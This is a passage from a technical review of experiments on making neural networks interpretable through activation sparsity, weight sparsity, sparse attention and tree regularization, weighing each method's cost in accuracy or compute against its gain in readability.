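Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalization after SoLU, which shifts and rescales a list of numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This recovered almost all of the lost performance. Across models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the combination performed like a baseline 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, a difference of about 0.01 nats in most cases. Results on downstream tests were also similar overall, though the new models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual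 knowledge. A loss of superposition should affect rare facts first, but one such difference among seven tests is weak evidence of this.

To measure interpretability, members of the team looked at the text passages that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% with SoLU. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of that difference is about nine percentage points, so the largest model may not have benefited at all. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so part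 of the gain did not come from SoLU.

Layer normalization can also restore features that SoLU has suppressed. Suppose four units have inputs $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ in one case and $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ in another. SoLU turns these into about $(1.96, 1.96, 0, 0)$ and $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$, so the second pattern looks much weaker. Layer normalization then turns both into $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The raters examined activations before this step, where the second pattern could pass for background noise, but the rest of the network receives it at the same strength as the first. The network can therefore still use suppressed features that people are less likely to notice.

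Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After normalization, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded. The team also later became more pessimistic about the ratings, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active.

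The final version's near-zero drop in performance is therefore poor evidence that a language model can do without superposition. The 30 to 50% figure is closer to a test of that, but it may be too high, because some of the drop may have come from activations that were badly scaled for training. The team suspected that SoLU caused this problem and first added the normalization to fix it.

### Forcing units to respond to one class

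Researchers had already tested a stricter idea on image classifiers, namely that each unit should respond to a single class of image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with a selectivity index for each unit:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They trained with the loss $L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$, where $\overline{SI}$ is the average index across the network, so a positive $\alpha$ raises selectivity and a negative one lowers it. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

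Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest increase tested. The accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet fell from a baseline of 51.6% to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. Lowering selectivity improved accuracy at first, to 53.6% at $\alpha = -1$, where the average selectivity index had fallen from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy was back at the baseline when the index reached 0.12. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a different network kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

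Class selectivity is a narrow version of interpretability, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that making units easy to read reduces accuracy. Suppose a unit detects wheels, which three classes out of ten have. Its meaning is plain, but its index is only 0.64, and the penalty would push it to respond to one kind of vehicle and ignore the others. Classes share parts, and a network that can't reuse a part detector has to learn it several times. The experiment also didn't impose sparsity. Most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs at $\alpha = 0.7$, by which point accuracy had already fallen. The experiment shows that forcing a particular meaning on units can greatly reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens when the meanings are learned in training.

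### Non-negative contrastive learning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, left that choice open in a self-supervised setting. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two altered copies of one picture similar representations, and different pictures dissimilar ones. Similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two representations and adds up the results. Their constraint is a ReLU at the end of the network:

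$$f_+(x) = \max(f(x), 0).$$

With this small change, about 90% of the dimensions were zero for any given picture, compared with almost none in ordinary contrastive learning. In the ordinary version, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a dot product of zero because the two terms cancel, even though both representations use both dimensions. Terms can't cancel without negative values, so two representations have zero similarity only if they share no active dimensions. Training that pushes different pictures towards zero similarity therefore pushes them onto different dimensions. The constraint also makes individual dimensions more likely to be meaningful. Rotating ordinary representations leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour one set of axes over another, but most rotations of non-negative representations would produce negative values, which the constraint forbids.

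Accuracy rose slightly with the constraint, which acts in the projector, a few extra layers that contrastive methods usually place after the encoder for training only. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of a large photograph collection, a linear probe on the projector's output scored 68.9% with the constraint and 66.8% without it. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 512 most active of the 2,048 dimensions, the constrained version still scored 68.9%, and the ordinary one scored 66.5%.

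In practice, people usually discard the projector and use the encoder's output, which the constraint doesn't touch directly. There the gains were smaller:

| Linear probe on the encoder's output | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-100 classes, restyled textures | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-100 classes, corrupted images | 34.5% | 36.1% |
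| ImageNet-100 classes, sketches | 27.1% | 28.0% |

The last three rows test robustness by using the encoder trained on ordinary photographs to classify altered pictures or drawings. The gain there averaged 1.4 points, about twice the gain on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures. This fits the idea that cleaner features are more robust, but the evidence is indirect because the probe used the unconstrained layer. It may be more useful to compare the constrained projector with the ordinary encoder's output, which is what someone without the constraint would use. The projector scored 68.9% and the ordinary encoder's output 68.7%, so the sparse representation did not measurably reduce accuracy.

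The constraint also raised accuracy in supervised training, from 76.1% to 78.6% for a network trained from scratch on ImageNet-100. The advantage fell to 0.8 points when the networks with and without the constraint both had extra layers before the classifier.

Requiring non-negative activations in the last layer did not reduce accuracy, while training for class selectivity reduced it a lot, partly because non-negativity is a mild constraint. Many networks already meet it in their hidden layers, where ReLUs make the outputs non-negative. The last layer also had 2,048 dimensions for 100 classes, so there was little pressure for classes to share dimensions. Wang and colleagues prove that if there are as many dimensions as underlying categories, giving one dimension to each category is optimal for the constrained loss. The method left the earlier layers unchanged, where superposition may matter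 more, so it makes a network's final representation of an image easier to read, but not the computation that produces it.

### Sparsity inside a small language model

The constraint should be harder to satisfy in a language model, which has many rare features. *Training for Interpretability*, another essay by the blogger hisku, compares several constraints on a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. It measures performance mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which was 19.8 for the baseline. It measures interpretability with a polysemanticity score, which is higher when a neuron responds in many unrelated kinds of context.

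| Constraint | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 10% of neurons active | 0.7 | 0.03 | about −30% |
| Penalty on the polysemanticity score | 0.5 | 0.02 | about −20% |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | 1.5 | 0.07 | about +15% |
| L1 penalty | 3 | 0.14 | about −5% |

Top-k raised the loss by about a quarter as much as the L1 penalty did, and it left only 10% of neurons active, compared with about 60% under L1. The essay attributes the difference to L1 dampening all activations without making neurons specialise, whereas top-k makes them compete. The correlation penalty reduced the correlation between neurons but made them harder to interpret, since two neurons can be uncorrelated even if each responds to a different mix of unrelated topics.

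These results come from one author, one tiny model and very simple text. A manual check supported the top-k result, but it covered only 20 neurons per model. Nine had a single clear meaning under top-k, compared with five in the baseline. Children's stories contain few of the rare facts that make superposition useful, so the loss of accuracy could be larger on ordinary text.

### When more sparsity makes a network harder to read

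About 35% of the neurons in the top-k model never became active on the validation data. These dead neurons take up capacity without contributing anything, so some of the measured accuracy loss may come from poor training rather than sparsity. Wang and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, with 86 of 512 dimensions inactive in one case. Their partial remedy, letting some training signal reach inactive units, worked on the CIFAR datasets but did worse than a plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

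With extreme sparsity, dead units can outnumber live ones. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, March 2026) reports experiments with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The experiments used two sets of synthetic images, dSprites (simple grey shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room). A top-k rule on a layer of 8,192 units gradually cut the number active per image from 500 to 50. Dead units rose from 1% to 34% on dSprites and from 5% to 63% on Shapes3D. An L1 penalty left 42% of units dead on dSprites and 91% on Shapes3D. Another 100 training passes through the data revived almost no dead units on dSprites and lowered the dead share on Shapes3D by about three percentage points.

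The error in the reconstructed images did not rise as units died, but interpretability, as Roy and colleagues measure it, collapsed. A researcher who tracked only performance would not have noticed. Roy and colleagues conclude that the collapse is intrinsic to sparsification.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The images vary in only five or six ways, so 50 active units may be more than enough to describe them, and many of the dead units may have been unnecessary. A better measure is the number of specialised units, which carry a lot of information about one factor such as shape or colour. On Shapes3D this number fell from 905 to 328. On dSprites the paper gives two figures for the final number, 1,188 and 328. It also gives 1,188 as the number before the cut, so there may have been no decline. The study didn't measure accuracy on any task, so it can show how interpretable extreme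 sparsity makes a network but not how much accuracy it loses.

### Adding neurons instead of sharing them

The argument that making a network interpretable greatly reduces its performance assumes a fixed number of neurons, but the real limit on training is usually compute, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each input. Such a model can have many times more neurons for about the same compute. If inactive neurons used no compute, a network could replace each shared neuron with several dedicated ones without using more, and superposition would lose most of its advantage. Real hardware doesn't fully achieve this, partly because neurons have to switch on in whole blocks.

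A newer architecture extends this idea by replacing every feedforward layer of a transformer, where most of the hard-to-interpret neurons are, with a large set of sparsely activated linear neurons. Leaving out the usual nonlinear function was key to achieving both performance and interpretability. At equal compute, these models reached lower perplexity than standard transformers across a range of budgets, so the constraint improved performance by that measure. But they generally have more parameters than standard transformers with the same compute, and so need more memory. Standard transformers could do better in a comparison at equal size.

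There is less evidence on interpretability. In a small case study, the active neurons formed clusters with related meanings and helped cause the model to recall facts. Researchers could study these neurons without training a second model to stand in for the first. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that they hold throughout a large model.

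## Sparse weights

Weight sparsity fixes most of a network's weights at exactly zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so a person tracing the computation can ignore it. This helps because a neuron in an ordinary transformer may respond to one recognisable thing and still take input from thousands of other units, so knowing what it responds to doesn't explain how the network computes its response. Limiting how many units are active at once does not limit how many connections each unit has. The loss in accuracy from weight sparsity depends largely on how much of the network the constraint covers.

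### A sparse final layer

The cheapest version changes only the last step. A classifier's final layer gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers have computed. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the earlier layers of trained networks as they were and refitted the final layer with an elastic net. This method adds to the loss a mix of the L2 and L1 penalties on the layer's weights $\beta$, and the L1 part produces the zeros:

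$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right).$$

On ImageNet, a layer that used about 20 features per class instead of 2,048 reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%, which is about 7% more errors.

On other tasks, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4% at classifying scenes into ten classes, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% at detecting insults in Wikipedia comments. The size of the gap depended partly on how Wong and colleagues chose the layer: they picked the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. A stricter tolerance would have narrowed the gap but left more features to inspect.

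People understood the sparse layers better than ordinary ones. Annotators saw pictures of five features that a model used for an unnamed class and guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one; random guessing would give 33%. Sparse layers also exposed a fault in a classifier of toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity, but it now treated them as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to some toxic comments changed their classification.

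Accuracy drops little partly because the network has already learned its features without any constraint. Fitting a linear layer to fixed features is also a convex problem, so the search does not get stuck on a poor solution. But the sparse layer only shows which features the output depends on. The layers that compute those features make up nearly all of the network and remain as dense as before.

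### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied the constraint to every weight matrix of a language model. The team, at OpenAI, trained small transformers to predict the next token (a word piece or symbol) of Python code. In each training step the optimizer updates the weights as usual, and a top-k rule then sets all but the largest to zero:

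$$W \leftarrow \text{Top}_K(W + \Delta W),$$

where $\Delta W$ is the update and $K$ is the number of weights kept. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The optimizer still computes an update for the weights at zero, so a missing connection can return if its update is large enough to put it among the top $K$. In place of this hard constraint, Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights, and it gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

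Training starts with a dense network. The fraction of nonzero weights then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. This annealing helped substantially, but only when the learning rate rose as the weights became sparser. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training.

The models also have a mild limit on activations, with 1 in 4 nonzero. Some activation sparsity improved the combination of loss and interpretability, but too much made it worse. One part of the model is dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the current token. People can read this table directly, and with it the sparse weights don't need to encode which tokens tend to follow which.

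### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to measure interpretability. In each task, the model chooses between two next tokens in a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on how it opened. Another is to continue a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable started as a set or a string. A third is to close a list with one bracket or two.

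For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a task loss of 0.15 nats, at which the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct token is about 86%. A circuit is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron or channel (one entry of a list that the model reads or writes), and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search method, pruning, learns an on-off switch for every node by minimising the task loss and the number of active nodes together.

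Pruning uses mean ablation, which freezes each node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data instead of setting it to zero. A frozen node carries no information about the particular input, but the rest of the network still receives a typical value from it. The interpretability score is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

At comparable pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

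### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best.

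1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The final token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type to the end of the string.
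4. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative value that of a single mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Only 41 edges connect its main components to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the full training data.

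In the circuit for nested lists, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This mechanism led to a prediction that in a very long list the average would drop too low and the model would close one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. An explanation of a sparse network had revealed a weakness of dense ones, which is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

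These three circuits are favourable cases because Gao and colleagues chose them for their apparent simplicity. They spent about a researcher-day on each. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, which would make the circuit hard to find without starting from its task. Circuits for more complex tasks still contained nodes with several functions.

### Worse loss at a fixed size, more compute at a fixed loss

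Setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed raises the loss and shrinks the circuits, which trades capability for interpretability. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowers the loss and also shrinks the circuits, so the tradeoff itself improves.

Doubling the width of each layer doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of possible connections between layers. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections, and with more neurons available, features don't have to share them as much. The larger model can also represent more functions, because the positions of the nonzero weights carry information as well as their values. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, and every fourfold increase in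 the total number of weights adds two more.

Widening has so far worked only up to a point. Gao and colleagues report that they had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Weights set to zero also use computing time. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of a dense model with comparable capability. For the SoLU models without normalization, the multiplier was at most about 2. If loss on Python scaled with compute at the exponent of 0.154 fitted to ordinary text, a sparse model would have two to three times the reducible loss of a dense model at equal compute. The comparison that found circuits 16 times smaller in the sparse model matched the models on loss, not compute, so the sparse model used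 far more compute.

Much of the problem is hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When nonzero weights are scattered at random, almost every block is mostly zeros, so the chip must either multiply the zeros or use the slower units. Gao and colleagues found the slower units worthwhile only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero. A chip designed for sparse networks would help, but it would need space for wiring between arbitrary points, so it couldn't be as dense as a conventional chip.

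Training also takes extra compute and memory because working out which connections to restore requires a dense calculation, the optimizer keeps statistics for every weight, and annealing begins with a dense model. Some of this inefficiency may be avoidable, since many neurons die during training and the search for good connections is probably far from optimal. The code Drori (2026) wrote for *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* trains weight-sparse models about three times faster than the code OpenAI released, which is useful but small compared with a factor of 100.

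Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models from scratch this way. In an essay on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes of "a terrible cost" but accepts the drawback of having to train a new model because doing so makes the circuits so clean.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The reliability of the 16-fold figure depends on the pruning used to obtain it. Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

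Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the full model does. One test used a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The equivalent task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can apparently assemble a small circuit for a behaviour that the original model doesn't have. It also changed what some nodes responded to. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned circuit.

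In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the other gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it didn't rely on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

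Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training. The tests used zero ablation, which sets unused nodes to zero. This usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which a researcher replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs. Dense models went through the same pruning, so sparse models may still have an advantage under a better method, but its size is uncertain.

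### What single weights do

Sparse models also score better on a measure that doesn't involve pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the places where a single weight matters can be described briefly. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places, each a small Python function that returns true or false at every position in a text.

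To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. They called this share the recovery. They then kept the weight only where the description did not apply, and called the share that returned the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats, and keeping it only at the positions its description covers reduces that rise to 0.0002, the recovery is 80%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes descriptions that score well just by covering nearly every position. In the strictest version, the average score must also reliably hold up on ten new samples of text.

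| Model | Nonzero weights interpretable on the original text | Reliably interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable description about sixfold. The zeros, about 98% of the sparse model, need no explanation and aren't counted. About 90% of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. A successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

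### Starting from a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency of sparse models: developing more efficient training methods, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second by training a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one. At each layer, a pair of maps called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training loss penalises inaccurate translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other.

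A researcher can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. When Gao and colleagues switched the channel for quotation type from double to single, the dense model assigned a much higher probability to a closing single quotation mark. A second edit, to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

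With a bridge, the dense model stays in use and its accuracy doesn't change. But someone still has to train the sparse model, and the explanation is only as accurate as the translation between the two models. Both experiments used four-layer models. For a frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged sparse model for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

A cheaper option is to make part of the existing model sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. The weights stay dense, and the constraint limits which tokens can exchange information for a given input. Each possible link between two tokens gets a gate that is either open or closed, and training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a ceiling $\tau$ on the loss:

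$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau.$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, and CE is the cross-entropy. The researcher chooses in advance how much performance to give up, and training increases sparsity as far as that limit allows.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention links still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
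| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. Across several tasks, circuits that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

Draye and colleagues describe this as sparsity without a loss of performance, which slightly overstates the result. With the floor of 1.69 and the exponent of 0.154 used earlier, the rise in loss from 2.25 to 2.29 corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.6. This conversion is rough because the floor depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. The multiplier is still far below the 100 to 1,000 for the weight-sparse models, and OLMo-7B is much larger than any of them. The sequences were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so performance could drop more on tasks that depend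 on distant parts of a long text. The feedforward layers remain as hard to read as before.

The newest approach looks for sparse weights inside a dense model's own matrices. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse ones:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K,$$

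where $h$ is a typical input to the layer and $\|A\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $A$. The product passes through a new set of units between $A$ and $B$, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data that competing methods used to train a replacement for the same layer. At equal loss, the resulting circuits also typically had fewer active connections.

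The method worked on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues have replaced all the attention and feedforward matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where the approximation errors accumulated and the nonzero values needed further training. If researchers keep running the original model and use the factors only to analyse it, the method is post hoc and does not reduce accuracy.

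## Networks constrained to resemble decision trees

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above 30. A small tree is a complete procedure that anyone can follow by hand from input to answer. A network with sparse weights has fewer connections to trace, but a reader still has to work out what they compute together. Researchers have tried to make neural networks as easy to follow as trees, either by adding a penalty that makes a network's predictions easy for a small tree to copy or by building a tree into the network.

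### Average path length

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced the penalty, which they call tree regularization. They first run the network on $N$ training inputs and fit a decision tree to its predictions, not to the true labels. They then count the tests that the tree applies to each input before it gives an answer, and take the average:

$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{pathlength}(\text{tree}_W, x_n).$$

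Here $W$ is the list of the network's weights and $\text{tree}_W$ is the tree that copies the network with those weights.

Suppose a network predicts which of 100 patients need a ventilator, and the tree fitted to it works like this:

1. If blood oxygen is normal, the answer is no. This settles 60 patients after one test.
2. Otherwise, if the breathing rate is above 30, the answer is yes. This settles 30 more after two tests.
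3. For the last 10, the answer depends on carbon dioxide, so they need three tests.

The average path length is $(60 \times 1 + 30 \times 2 + 10 \times 3)/100 = 1.5$. If the ten hardest patients needed two more tests each, the average would rise only to 1.7. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the total number of tests in the tree because a few unusual cases can have long explanations without raising the average much.

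### Making the path length trainable

Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged, so the gradient of the path length is zero. Occasionally the change produces a different tree, and the path length jumps.

Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network, the surrogate $\hat\Omega$, which takes all the main network's weights as its input and estimates the path length. They collect weight settings $W_1, \dots, W_J$ from recent training steps, add some random ones, compute the true path length for each, and train the surrogate to minimise

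$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat\Omega(W_j)\big)^2,$$

plus a small penalty on the surrogate's own weights. The main network then minimises $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\hat\Omega(W)$. The surrogate's estimates get worse as the main network changes, so it needs retraining at intervals.

The extra computing time is modest for small networks. On speech data, a pass through the training set took 3,977 seconds with surrogate training and 2,116 seconds with an ordinary L2 penalty. Retraining the surrogate once every 25 passes reduced the average to 2,191 seconds. But the surrogate takes every weight as an input, and the largest network in these experiments had about 55,000 weights. For a network with a billion weights, a surrogate with 25 hidden units, the size Wu and colleagues used, would need 25 billion weights of its own.

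### Path length against accuracy

Most of the experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps. Wu and colleagues scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

In a synthetic task, the labels followed a short logical rule. Without the tree penalty, a GRU with 20 units reached an AUC of 0.934 with a path length of 37. With the penalty, it reached 0.944 with a path length of 22 and 0.906 with a path length of 9. A small tree can express the rule, so the constraint added little approximation error. But the rise from 0.934 to 0.944 mostly reflects an oversized network, because a 10-unit GRU with no penalty scored 0.950.

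The penalty lowered performance more on real speech. The task was to pick out stop consonants, such as "b" and "g", in recordings of 630 speakers.

| Model | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no penalty | 0.962 | 69 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.929 | 47 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 500$ | 0.900 | 28 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 700$ | 0.863 | 25 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 0.708 | 17 |
| Decision tree trained on the labels | 0.867 | 59 |

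Cutting the path length from 69 to 28 raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.8% to 10%. Wu and colleagues consider trees with a path length of up to 25 small enough to follow by hand, and at that length the AUC had fallen to 0.863.

*Beyond Sparsity* claims interpretability "without sacrificing predictive power", which is fair only in comparison with the L1 and L2 penalties. On the speech data, at path lengths of 20 to 30, the tree penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those penalties. The advantage was about the same on records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, at path lengths of 2 to 10, and was 0.03 to 0.15 on one HIV outcome, a low count of CD4 immune cells.

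A simpler alternative is to train a smaller network, and the paper's appendix shows that this often worked better. On the sepsis data, a GRU with only five units and no tree penalty predicted ventilator use with an AUC of 0.880, and its path length averaged 9.1 over the five outcomes. A 100-unit GRU with a strong tree penalty had a similar path length, 9.6, but an AUC of only 0.834. On the speech data, a five-unit GRU scored 0.945 at a path length of 49, while the penalised 75-unit GRU scored 0.930 at 56. The penalty was most useful for reaching path lengths shorter than a smaller network could achieve, since even a one-unit GRU had a path length of 43 on the speech data.

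Wu and colleagues also combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment to one of a fixed number of states and predicts from that state. The GRU only corrected the hidden Markov model's errors, and the penalty applied only to the GRU. On speech, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.929 at a path length of 10, where a GRU alone performed close to chance. But that path length excludes the hidden Markov model, which contributes most of the prediction. A tree that copies a 50-state hidden Markov model on this task has a path length of 64.

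### How well the tree describes the network

The tree approximates the network, which still makes the predictions. Wu and colleagues measure fidelity, the share of test examples on which the two agree. It ranged from 81% for deaths in hospital among sepsis patients to 93% for several other outcomes, and was 85% on speech. These figures can overstate how similar the tree and network are when an outcome is rare, because two models that nearly always predict "no" will agree most of the time, however they reach their predictions.

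Wu and colleagues want the network to be simple on most inputs and to depart from the tree on difficult ones, where the extra complexity helps. But the tree then fails to explain the difficult cases, which are often the ones a doctor most wants explained.

A sepsis specialist found the tree for ventilator use sensible because its tests all concerned breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of dying, which led to useful hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But the tree's fidelity to the network was about 81%, so this prediction may have been an error in the tree rather than something the network had learned.

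### An independent test

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, got usable results from tree regularization on only three of eight datasets. On the others, a stronger penalty did not reliably shorten the trees. They suspect that the two networks together have too many settings that can go wrong.

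Their own penalty needs no surrogate:

$$\Omega(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_l \|W_l\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \|W_l^\top W_l - I\|_1,$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term, an ordinary L1 penalty, pushes each neuron towards using a single input, which is also what a test in an ordinary decision tree does. The second discourages neurons from all using the same input. Training was 30 to 70 times faster than with tree regularization.

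On the seven real datasets, all tabular, this penalty produced accurate networks that small trees could copy. On a hospital readmissions dataset, fidelity rose from 81% without a penalty to 92% with it. Tree regularization did clearly better on an artificial problem with a curved boundary between the classes.

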